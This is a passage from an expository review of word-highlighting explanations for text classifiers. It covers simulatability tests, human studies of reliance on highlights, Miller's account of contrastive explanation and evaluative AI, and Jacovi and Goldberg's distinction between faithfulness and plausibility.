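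Hiding the class names, so that the simulator has to predict "Class_0" or "Class_1", prevents it from answering from its own knowledge of the task, but also lets an explanation score well by revealing what the labels mean. The researchers demonstrated this with an explanation that only names the class the classifier predicted, such as "surgeon". It added an insignificant 0.2 points when the class names were visible, but 13.8 points when they were hidden, which was 2.2 points more than the best genuine method.

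Word highlights could leak the labels in the same way, although the researchers tested this only with concepts. If "dentistry" is highlighted in texts labelled "Class_1", a simulator can infer what the class is and solve the task itself, even if the classifier relied on something else in most of the texts.

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors, since its behaviour differs from the right answer in these cases. They also recommend including an explanation that deliberately leaks the label, so that a good score for a genuine method can be interpreted. Researchers should use several simulators, preferably strong ones, report the results for each separately, and run enough repetitions to show the size and significance of the effects. The tasks should be new or difficult enough that a simulator cannot solve them from prior knowledge.

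The language models used in place of human readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task themselves.

### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs

Some tasks depend on how two texts relate, which scores for single words cannot express. Suppose a model has to check the claim that a riot took place in the most populous county in the USA, and the evidence places it in Los Angeles County. A highlight might mark "USA" and "California" separately, while a token-pair explanation links them. A span-pair explanation links whole phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". Sun's 2026 thesis, which reprints an earlier comparison of the three formats, uses this example.

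Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) made that comparison in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, using two small models, BERT and BART. The models checked claims against evidence and judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers scored words and word pairs with Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients. To get span pairs, they treated the word pairs as links in a network, used an algorithm to group closely connected words, and averaged the scores within each group.

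They then trained students to imitate the models, using brackets and ranks to mark the top-scoring items in the text. All three formats marked about the same number of words. The table shows the students' gains over training without explanations, averaged over the three scoring methods. The gains are in points of F1, a measure of accuracy that reflects how well a model identifies each class.

| Model and task | Tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
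|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, whether a sentence follows | +1.7 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| BERT, fact-checking | +2.6 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| BART, whether a sentence follows | +5.2 | +4.2 | +7.3 |
| BART, fact-checking | +3.0 | +3.1 | +3.9 |

Span pairs did best on average in all four settings, but individual results varied widely. Gains ranged from 0.7 to 8.3 points for tokens and from 1.8 to 7.9 for span pairs, and the largest single gain came from tokens. Token pairs were no better than tokens overall. Token-pair scores were usually spread more evenly over many items, which makes it harder to pick out a few that matter.

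Changing how the explanations were presented could reverse their ranking. With integrated gradients on BERT's sentence task, span pairs did better than tokens (4.2 points versus 1.3) when brackets marked them in the text. When the researchers listed the same items after the text instead, tokens did slightly better (3.7 points versus 3.5).

These students also saw the explanations during the test. Which words are highlighted depends on the model's prediction, so the highlights can reveal that prediction, as with the trivial highlights that Pruthi and colleagues used. Sun and colleagues argue that showing the highlights is safe because they contain only words from the input, but the choice of words can still give the prediction away. The simulatability test also had no random highlights for comparison. For both reasons, it is unclear how much of the advantage of span pairs comes from better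 information about the model.

Other results suggest that span pairs might appeal to readers more than they should. Span pairs matched the words that human annotators had marked as relevant better than single tokens did. But deleting them was less likely to change the model's prediction than deleting the same number of top-scoring tokens, because the spans included words with little effect.

### From a simulator's score to a reader's understanding

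In Pruthi and colleagues' test with 30 crowdworkers, the people did best with random highlights, while the student models learned most from attention highlights. The differences between the groups were too uncertain to establish any ranking. The test therefore does not show that automated simulatability correlates strongly with human studies, although Sun and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that it does. Hong and Roth call it an open question how closely a simulator's results match human thinking.

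If an explanation helps a simulator, that shows at most that the explanation contains information some system can use. People may not be able to use it. In the furniture-price experiment by Chen and colleagues, a small network benefited far more from LIME scores than people did. A simulator's failure to improve is just as hard to interpret, because a simulator that solves the task itself may not use information that would help a person.

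The language models that replace human readers also receive explanations as text, so these tests cannot detect the errors people make when reading a heatmap. A display that misleads people may therefore pass.

Tests with language models in place of human readers are useful mainly for ruling out false successes before a study with people. If random highlights, a leaked label or another model's explanation improve predictions of the model's answers just as much, the test has not shown that the explanation conveys anything about that particular model. A good test would concentrate on inputs where two models give different answers. An explanation of one model should then help the reader, whether a person or a program, predict that model's answers but not the other's.

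## Do highlights help people notice a wrong answer or a bad reason?

Highlights tend to make people accept a model's answer more often, but experiments have not shown that highlights reliably help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People have sometimes recognised from highlights that a model was relying on a shortcut, mainly when the shortcut was a word plainly unrelated to the question.

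Many studies measure only how well people do a task with a model's help, and people can improve at the task without understanding the model any better. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 87% of the time will be right 87% of the time and catch none of its mistakes. Relying on a model appropriately means accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. People can do that from their own knowledge of the subject, without understanding the model's reasons. But to recognise that a model is using a shortcut, they have to judge its reasons.

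### Higher accuracy from following the model

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, the same task Arora and colleagues later used for their editing experiment. Their linear model classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews.

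| What participants saw with the review | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Heatmap | slightly more |
| Model's prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap coloured the ten words with the largest weights in shades of blue. It did not show whether a word pointed towards "genuine" or "fake", since that would have given away the prediction. The heatmap alone produced a small but statistically significant gain, though this may have come from the practice reviews. One practice review was a fake with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern in later reviews.

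Adding the heatmap to the prediction raised accuracy by more than ten points. But the model was so much better than the participants that anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. People who saw both followed 78.7% of the predictions. If r is the share of right predictions they followed and w the share of wrong ones, then

0.87r + 0.13w = 0.787 (predictions followed)

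0.87r + 0.13(1 − w) = 0.725 (correct judgements)

By this calculation, participants followed about 79% of the right predictions (r) and 74% of the wrong ones (w). Lai and Tan found no significant difference between the two rates for this group. Someone who followed a random 78.7% of the predictions would have been right about 71% of the time, so participants' ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones explains little of their 72.5% accuracy.

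Another group saw the predictions with randomly chosen words highlighted. They followed 73.4% of the predictions, also significantly more than people who saw the predictions alone. The content of the real heatmap made some difference, but much of its effect came from the mere presence of highlights. Participants also followed the model more when told it was only 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy.

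### Accepting right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested people with a model that was no better than they were, so following it blindly was a poor strategy. The study used 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews. In each set, the model judged 42 correctly as positive or negative and 8 incorrectly, which is about as well as people do. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Those with the model's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some groups also saw LIME highlights. Each group had about 100 people.

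On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the model's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either they or the model alone. When highlights were added, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Highlights brought no significant gain on the book reviews either.

This overall result combines two opposite effects on the beer reviews. People who saw the words supporting the model's recommendation did slightly better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. According to the paper's abstract, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness". Results from a third task, questions from a law school admission test, also fit that conclusion, though the explanations there were written sentences rather than highlights. The book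 review results do not fit it, because people who saw the highlights did about 5% better on the model's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on book reviews were easier to notice because most people judged those reviews correctly on their own. Participants who saw the model fail on easy cases may have learned to ignore it. Of those given book reviews, 30% reported mostly ignoring the model, compared with 23% of those given beer reviews. This explanation is plausible, but each result depends on only eight reviews. Highlights can therefore increase acceptance of wrong advice, but they don't always.

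Highlights might lead people to accept a wrong answer by drawing attention to the words that support it. If a review starts with praise and ends with a complaint, and the model wrongly calls it positive, the highlights fall on the praise. A person may read that and stop. Some participants reported using the highlights to skim. Another version of the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer, in a second colour. This seemed to make people less willing to accept wrong advice, but it also lost some of the benefit when the advice was right, and overall accuracy did not improve.

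*HoT* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a different kind of highlight. A language model marks the facts in a question and the places in its own answer that use them, so the highlights are part of the answer, not attribution scores. In a study with 63 students, checking an answer took about 47 seconds with these highlights instead of 62, almost 25% less time. But the highlights tended to make the students believe that an answer was correct.

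### Fading the words that people find irrelevant

Greying out the highlights that people were likely to consider irrelevant did help them reject wrong answers. In *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), people judged film reviews with the help of a BERT model and LIME highlights. The researchers chose reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them. Earlier participants had said which highlighted words they considered relevant to a review's verdict, and a program learned from their answers which highlights to turn grey.

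People agreed with 31.5% of the model's wrong predictions when they saw the selective display, compared with 44.4% when they saw ordinary highlights. They still accepted about 95% of its right predictions, so their overall accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%. This improvement in reliance appeared only when each participant saw a different random set of reviews. When everyone saw the same 20 reviews, the display had no significant effect. The study had no group without highlights, so the selective display may have only removed a harm that ordinary highlights cause.

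The improvement probably did not come from a better understanding of the model. When the model was wrong, fading the supposedly irrelevant words raised the share of coloured words that supported the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. This made the display more useful for judging the review, but it represented the model less accurately because LIME had given the grey words high scores too. If the model treats "this" as a sign of a bad film, for example, fading the word makes that shortcut harder to see. Participants still felt they understood the model better.

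Lai and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. To help find faults in a model, they suggest emphasising the words that people would not expect it to use, but they did not test this.

### Why a true score can look wrong

Unexpected words are hard to interpret, because a strange association may still be genuine. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) studied this with linear classifiers of Amazon product reviews. In these classifiers, "problems" is a sign of a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" is a sign of a negative review, because people rarely praise a car part for fitting but complain when it does not fit.

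The 300 participants each saw four such words, one at a time, with no review for context. For each word, they judged whether it indicated a positive or negative review, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The researchers counted "yes" as the right answer to the second question because removing any of these words made the classifier significantly less accurate.

Without help, participants got the direction right 50% of the time, and only 25% of their responses both gave the right direction and accepted the word as evidence. Guessing on both questions would produce the same figures. These figures don't apply to words in general, because the researchers deliberately picked puzzling words rather than easy ones like "great" and "terrible".

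Five other groups had help. Some saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word. Others saw 50 of those reviews, half positive, or a list of common phrases containing the word, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes". Two groups saw the chart with the reviews or phrases. The table shows where each kind of help was significantly better than no help.

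| Help | Right direction | Right direction and accepted as evidence | Valid examples of how people use the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Reviews | no | yes | yes |
| Phrases | yes | no (p = 0.056) | yes |
| Reviews and pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Phrases and pie chart | yes | yes | yes |

Only the phrases and pie chart together improved all three. The chart shows the direction, so participants could get it right without knowing the reason. People who saw only the chart did not find it more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no help. The phrases supplied the reason. They can also explain why "minutes" counts as positive for car products, where it describes quick installation, and as negative for pet products, which may last only minutes.

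A heatmap has neither the chart nor the phrases. A reader who sees "problems" in the colour for "positive" may conclude that the scores are wrong, just as a participant in an earlier study could not see why a red full stop would matter. Another reader may believe the score but wrongly assume that the classifier understood the phrase "no problems". The classifier scores words separately, and it may never have seen "no" in training, because the researchers had removed very common words and standard lists of such words include "no".

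This also means that participants who refused to accept "problems" as evidence had a reasonable objection, because a linear classifier gives the word the same positive weight even in "nothing but problems". The association is real and improves accuracy, but it is arguably a shortcut. The experiment tested whether people would accept such associations, so it didn't show whether they could tell a good reason from a bad one. A pie chart would make any shortcut look convincing, since shortcuts predict the right answer in the data.

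An unexpected attribution can also distract people from other relevant information. In a field experiment at a European public employment service (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*), counsellors used a model's risk assessment to help judge whether newly registered people were at risk of long-term unemployment. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six most important features by SHAP score, while those at three others did not. Counsellors made worse decisions when the display included a feature that contradicted their beliefs. The researchers propose that the conflict drew counsellors' attention to that feature and away from other relevant ones. The data were tabular, but a surprising word in a heatmap could have the same effect.

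### Why people prefer a written explanation

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared word highlighting with explanations written by ChatGPT. Each person saw six product reviews, each with both kinds of explanation for why the review was genuine or fake. The highlights came from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a classifier's output score back through its layers to the words.

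The researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then instructed ChatGPT to explain its verdicts in those terms. For one review, ChatGPT pointed out that the writer said they had bought the product both for a daughter's Christmas and for a son's birthday, and that the praise was generic. The highlighting coloured individual words in the same review, so it could not show that two statements contradicted each other.

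Participants compared the two kinds of explanation on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). On average, they preferred written explanations on satisfaction (1.33), ease of understanding (1.31), trust (1.22), help with the decision (1.20), persuasiveness (1.04) and mental effort (0.83). Apart from mental effort, these were hardly separate results. Satisfaction and ease of understanding had a correlation of 0.99, so the questionnaire mostly measured how much people liked each explanation overall.

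In their comments, most participants called the highlighting confusing, arbitrary or incomplete. It showed them which words mattered to the verdict but not why. One wrote, "I cannot understand what it means". Some wanted fewer highlights, or a short note beside each one explaining its relevance. A few liked highlighting because it was quick to read. Naveed and colleagues think the task was part of the problem, because genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so single words rarely look like evidence.

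These are good reasons to dislike highlighting, but they don't show that the written explanations were more accurate. The researchers did not test how faithful either kind of explanation was, or whether participants judged reviews more accurately. The explanations also described different systems, since the highlights came from an existing classifier while ChatGPT explained its own verdicts. ChatGPT had classified every review correctly, so the study cannot show whether ChatGPT's explanations would have persuaded people of a wrong verdict. If the classifier did rely on arbitrary words, participants who found the highlights arbitrary had understood something true about it.

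Bansal and colleagues had already found that people can rate explanations as more useful without making more accurate judgments. In one version of their display, a researcher picked the highlighted phrases by hand. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the automatic ones, but they did not judge the reviews significantly more accurately.

### When people do recognise a shortcut

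The best-known success with text comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's paper introducing LIME. They trained two classifiers to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied on words from message headers, such as "host" and "posting". The researchers removed many of these cues before training the other. The first classifier was more accurate on posts from the same collection (94% against 89%) but less accurate on religious web pages from elsewhere (57% against 69%).

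Crowdworkers saw the two classifiers' most important words side by side and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. With LIME explanations, 89% chose correctly when a program had picked the examples to cover the most important words, and 75% did when the examples were picked at random.

Several things made this shortcut easy to recognise. It consisted of single words, which highlights can show, and anyone with a basic knowledge of religion could see that "posting" has nothing to do with it. Participants also had a better classifier for comparison, and their task was to find the worse one. People who are trying to get an answer rarely use highlights to look for bad reasoning. When Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the model's help, 42% of those with explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% said they used them to check the model's reasoning.

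Without an obviously irrelevant cue, choosing the better model is much harder. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave 796 crowdworkers a similar task with two models that predicted New York Airbnb prices. One model had been trained on New York listings. The other was less accurate because it had been trained on Los Angeles listings. People picked the better model 61.6% of the time when shown SHAP scores and 54.8% of the time when shown random scores. They may have beaten chance with the random scores by choosing the model with the smaller displayed error. Both models used sensible features, such as the number of bedrooms, so neither model's scores looked absurd.

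A highlighted word can also look absurd without being a shortcut. Qu and colleagues mention an earlier finding that "Chicago" is a strong sign of a fake review in a collection of Chicago hotel reviews. A reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted may think it is as irrelevant as "posting". Ribeiro and colleagues showed that "posting" was a bad cue by testing the classifier on text from another source, and a heatmap of a single review does not contain that information.

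## What does Miller's account of explanation imply about token scores?

Research on how people explain things to each other suggests that word scores can contribute to an explanation but aren't one on their own. This would account for the common complaint that highlighting shows which words mattered but not why. But most of the research concerns what people ask for and find satisfying, so it doesn't establish that explanations more like the ones people give each other would lead to more accurate beliefs about a model.

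In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complains that most researchers who build explanation methods rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He thinks the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

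Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, had checked this on a workshop's reading list. Of 17 papers on the topic, 11 cited no relevant research on human explanation, and only one derived its method from such research. Only four evaluated their explanations with data from experiments with people. The LIME paper cited no research on human explanation, but Miller and colleagues praised it for its series of experiments with people. The sample was small and describes the field in 2017. Most of the human experiments on highlights described so far came later.

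### What people expect of an explanation

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" works if the alternative, called the contrast case, was leaving the door closed. It fails if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason for that too. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

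Miller illustrates the rule with an imaginary program that classifies spiders, insects and the like from a simple table of features. Eight legs explain why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle". The number of eyes explains why it labelled another picture "fly" rather than "beetle", since both have six legs. An experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon supports the rule. People asked to explain why robots belonged to a category mentioned fewer features than people asked to describe the robots, and concentrated on those that set the category apart.

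Van Bouwel and Weber dispute that all "why" questions have a contrast case. They argue that people who are merely curious may want the whole chain of causes, and that contrastive questions typically come from people who have seen something unexpected.

People also select a few causes from many. Kahneman and Tversky ran an experiment using a story in which a Mr Jones dies in a car crash. The story is a few paragraphs long, but a diagram of it contains over 20 events and 30 causes. Participants completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read that he took an unusual route home tended to change the route, while those who read that he left work early tended to change the time. In general, people prefer abnormal causes. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but faulty seals are a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch.

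Statistics explain less than causes do. If all the balls in a bag are red, that explains why someone drew a red ball, but not why that ball is red. A better explanation of its color is that someone painted it. People also don't always choose the most likely explanation. Tania Lombrozo described a patient to participants whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Participants tended to choose the single disease unless the combination was much more likely.

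Finally, explanation is a social exchange in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already knows. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants explained why a boy called George had assaulted someone in a school fight. They cited different causes depending on whether they believed the listener already knew about George or about the fight.

Listeners assume that what they hear is relevant. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant details about the student made the predictions less extreme in both cases. Miller reports that this "dilution effect" disappeared in a later study when participants learned that the details were randomly selected.

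### From human explanation to coloured words

Miller calls finding causes and displaying them to a person "causal attribution", which he says is not necessarily explanation. He adds that a person could build an explanation from such a display, but that it is unreasonable to expect this of most lay users. He also warns that less relevant causes may dilute the important ones. Miller makes these claims about chains of causes in general and does not assess heatmaps, so applying them to token scores requires a further inference.

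Yin and Neubig (2022) applied contrastive explanation to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They point out that a language model chooses each word from tens of thousands, and that each choice settles many things at once, including grammar, tense and meaning. An ordinary heatmap mixes the evidence for all of them. In their example, GPT-2 continued the text "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". One can ask why it wrote "barking" rather than "crying", or rather than "walking".

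Some invented numbers show why the two questions need different highlights. Suppose that deleting a word from the text lowers the logits of the three candidates by these amounts:

| Deleted word | Fall for "barking" | Fall for "crying" | Fall for "walking" | "Barking" rather than "crying" | "Barking" rather than "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "from" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
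| "stop" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns are differences between the falls. A difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so the 3 for "dog" means that this word multiplies the probability of "barking" relative to "crying" by about 20. It doesn't raise the probability of "barking" relative to "walking", because dogs do both. "Stop" raises that ratio by a factor of about 7, since people more often want to stop a nuisance like barking than a walk.

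An ordinary heatmap for "barking" shows only the first column of falls, so "from" is the darkest word. "From" has the same role here as oxygen in the Challenger disaster. Without it, the model would probably not have chosen a word ending in "-ing", but it favours all three candidates equally. Yin and Neubig found that gradient × input often gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction. That score may be correct, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the model did not write "crying".

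This objection is weaker for a classifier with only two labels, because when a reader asks why a review was labelled positive, the only alternative label is negative. But the reader may still be comparing the review with another one and wondering why that one was labelled differently.

The other two criticisms are inferences from Miller's survey. One is that a heatmap of a 200-word text shows 200 influences, most of them small, while a person would name one or two. Showing only the highest scores does not fully solve this, because people pick causes that are abnormal or that differ from the contrast case, and the highest-scoring word in the example is "from". If the dilution effect applies to heatmaps, the many pale words could also make readers less sure about the dark ones.

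The other criticism is that a reader cannot ask follow-up questions about a heatmap and get answers from it. In Miller's imaginary dialogue, the user asks why the program chose "spider" rather than "beetle", then how it counted eight legs, and then how it knows that spiders have eight. The last answer refers to the training data, which the scores for a single input don't reveal. This criticism applies mainly to static displays. In the editing experiment with hotel reviews, participants could ask "what if?" by changing a word and watching the highlights and the model's confidence update.

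The finding about statistics applies less directly, because a removal score describes a causal effect in the model rather than a correlation. But the model may have learned the association behind the score from correlations in its training data, and readers may want a reason for that association. In the experiment with the word "problems", the example phrases gave such a reason, but the pie chart did not.

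Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg also use research on human explanation, but they draw a different conclusion, about the intentions readers attribute to a model. The next section covers it.

### Baselines as contrast cases

Defenders of attribution methods can reply that some methods already make a comparison. Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline. Shapley values, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes them, divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites Miller's finding and outlines several ways to read Shapley values as contrastive statements.

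In the toy model of "not bad", each baseline corresponds to a different question. With "not" as the baseline, "bad" scores 2, which explains why the model's output is higher for "not bad" than for "not". With "bad" as the baseline, "not" scores 3, which explains why the output is higher for "not bad" than for "bad". An empty baseline gives scores of 1 and 0, but few readers would ask the question it corresponds to.

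A heatmap doesn't show which of these questions it answers. *The Explanation Game* (2019) attributes the differences between several Shapley methods to the reference inputs each uses, and argues against treating this choice as an implementation detail. It recommends that the person receiving the explanation consciously choose the references. That would solve much of the problem, although few laypeople could choose them without help.

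A baseline provides a contrast with an alternative input, but "crying" is an alternative output. Changing the baseline for the dog sentence would still produce scores that explain only "barking". To explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", a method must score each token by its contribution to the difference between the two words' logits.

### Tools for diagnosis and tools for experts

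Another reply is that a tool for finding faults in a model need not resemble a conversation between people. Miller limits his survey to "everyday" explanations of particular events, and he accepts that his recommendations won't suit every application. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they improve a decision. One of the uses it considers is searching for threats in a model's behaviour. By that standard, even a list of 200 scores is a good explanation if it helps an engineer find a shortcut the model uses.

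This reply is persuasive, because what people like in an explanation can conflict with what is true. Lombrozo's participants favoured a simple explanation even when it was less likely. People also more readily accept explanations that agree with what they already believe, but a model's shortcuts are often unexpected. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better for gaining trust or getting someone to act. It would not be better for a reader who wants to know what drives the model. The selective highlights for film reviews, which greyed out words that people considered irrelevant, had a similar problem.

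One experiment in the survey counts against giving people only a few causes. Kulesza and colleagues varied how accurate and how complete the explanations of a song recommender were, then tested participants' mental models. Explanations that were both accurate and complete produced the best mental models but took more effort. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than accuracy. The result may not transfer to heatmaps, because the system recommended songs rather than classifying text, but it shows that people do not always learn most from the kind of explanation they would naturally give.

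Experts might also use scores as data and construct the explanation themselves. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) similarly calls a simplified approximation of a complicated model a "do it yourself kit" with which a trained practitioner can answer "what if" questions and produce contrastive explanations. The paper adds that handing people the kit seems to make explanation harder than it needs to be.

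A heatmap gives an expert less to work with than a simplified model does. An expert can run a simplified model on a changed input, but cannot work out the toy model's four outputs from two word scores. Besides the heatmap, the expert needs access to the model or scores for several contrast cases. Training alone may not be enough, since few of the data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* could accurately describe what their tools' charts showed.

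### Miller's proposal: evidence instead of recommendations

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) questions whether a system should recommend an answer at all. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always offers an opinion on the right decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Most explanation tools work like Bluster, an approach Miller calls recommendation-driven support. He proposes hypothesis-driven support, or "evaluative AI", which works like Prudence.

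Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without ranking them. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma. The tool then lists the evidence for it, including the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding, and the evidence against it, such as the lesion's asymmetric shape and itchiness. The doctor can do the same for the other diagnoses, compare any two, and decide. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes working software of this kind for images of skin cancer.

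Miller argues that this suits the way good decision-makers think. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best trainees quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

Token scores could still contribute, since Miller lists feature importance among the methods that can supply evidence. For a hotel review, a tool might show which words favour "genuine" and which favour "fake", without giving a verdict. But Miller distinguishes judging whether the system's reasoning is sound from judging the world, for example what disease a patient has, and evaluative AI mainly aims to support the second. A doctor could use it to reach a better diagnosis without knowing why the model favours a particular one.

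He expects the approach to take more mental effort and concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He recommends it for medium- or high-stakes decisions when there is time to explore the options.

### Tests of the proposal

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They measured the evidence that a feature xᵢ, such as the age of the house, gives for a price class h:

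weight of evidence = log [P(xᵢ | h) / P(xᵢ | not h)]

A positive weight supports h, and a negative weight counts against it. The formula compares h with an explicit contrast case, all the other price classes together. Each participant judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about six of them. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model's prediction, whether or not they could see the prediction. The Brier score measures both accuracy and confidence, and lower is better.

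| What participants saw | Brier score | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence about it | 0.29 | 82% | 74% |
| The same evidence without the prediction | 0.30 | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence about all three prices, no prediction | 0.27 | 76% | 53% |

People who saw evidence about all three prices agreed with right predictions 22 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points for people who saw the prediction. This is better than just following the model less, and it took no more time. But no group saw both the prediction and the evidence about all three prices, so the benefit may come from the additional evidence rather than from withholding the prediction.

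Evidence could still mislead people. In a follow-up study where people explained their choices, the evidence for one expensive house pointed clearly to a medium price, and everyone chose "medium". Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence".

In a newer test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some had no help, some saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, with or without further information, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. All groups were about equally accurate, but people who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

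The groups differed in how much evidence they required before accepting a theme. Benk and Miller measured this with

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes that people accepted, F is the share of false themes they accepted, and Z converts a share into a position on a normal distribution. A higher c means that people demand more evidence, and 0 means that they lean neither way. Recommendations lowered c by 0.19, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. Exploring the evidence lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant, though the margin of about 0.12 leaves room for an effect as large as that of a plain recommendation.

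Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". Whether it does harm depends on the task. The baseline was 1.16, so people without help were very reluctant to accept a theme, and recommendations moved them closer to neutral. The shift would matter more when a false positive does serious harm, such as when an investigator accuses the wrong person.

Both experiments tested whether people make better decisions with evidence than with recommendations, not whether the evidence helps them understand the model better. Neither used highlighted text or asked participants to predict what the model would do with another input.

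## Why do Jacovi and Goldberg say that a faithful highlight can still mislead?

A highlight can correctly show which words a model used and still mislead readers about how the model reached its decision. People mark a text for a purpose, such as summarising it or supporting an opinion, and readers tend to assume a similar purpose behind a model's highlights. A highlight can meet the usual definition of faithfulness even if the model doesn't work the way they assume. The best evidence for this criticism comes from models designed to produce their own explanations, so applying it to ordinary heatmaps requires a separate argument.

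### A convincing explanation can be unfaithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object that researchers often don't separate plausibility from faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge would rely on reasons the model never used.

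Asking people whether an explanation looks right can't reveal the problem, because they can only compare it with the reasons they would expect. If they knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that depend on human labels of what is correct. A model may reach a wrong answer from words no person would mark, and a faithful explanation has to show those words.

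Better decisions also don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking heatmaps more and so make better decisions, even though none of the colours reflect what the model did. The selective highlights for film reviews had a milder version of this problem, since they led to better decisions but represented the model less accurately.

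Tests that avoid human opinion still need assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature, without necessarily endorsing them. Some researchers assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Others assume that a model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs has reasoned similarly about them, so the explanations should be similar too. Tests that delete the highest-scoring words assume that some words matter more than others and that each word contributes independently. The words in "not bad" don't contribute independently, because "not" changes the effect of "bad".

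Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so the two will always differ on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it unproductive to keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. They left it to others to develop such a measure. It would have to specify a purpose, since the removal scores for "not bad" are good enough for someone who wants to delete one word but useless for someone who wants to delete both.

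### Models that see only the highlighted words

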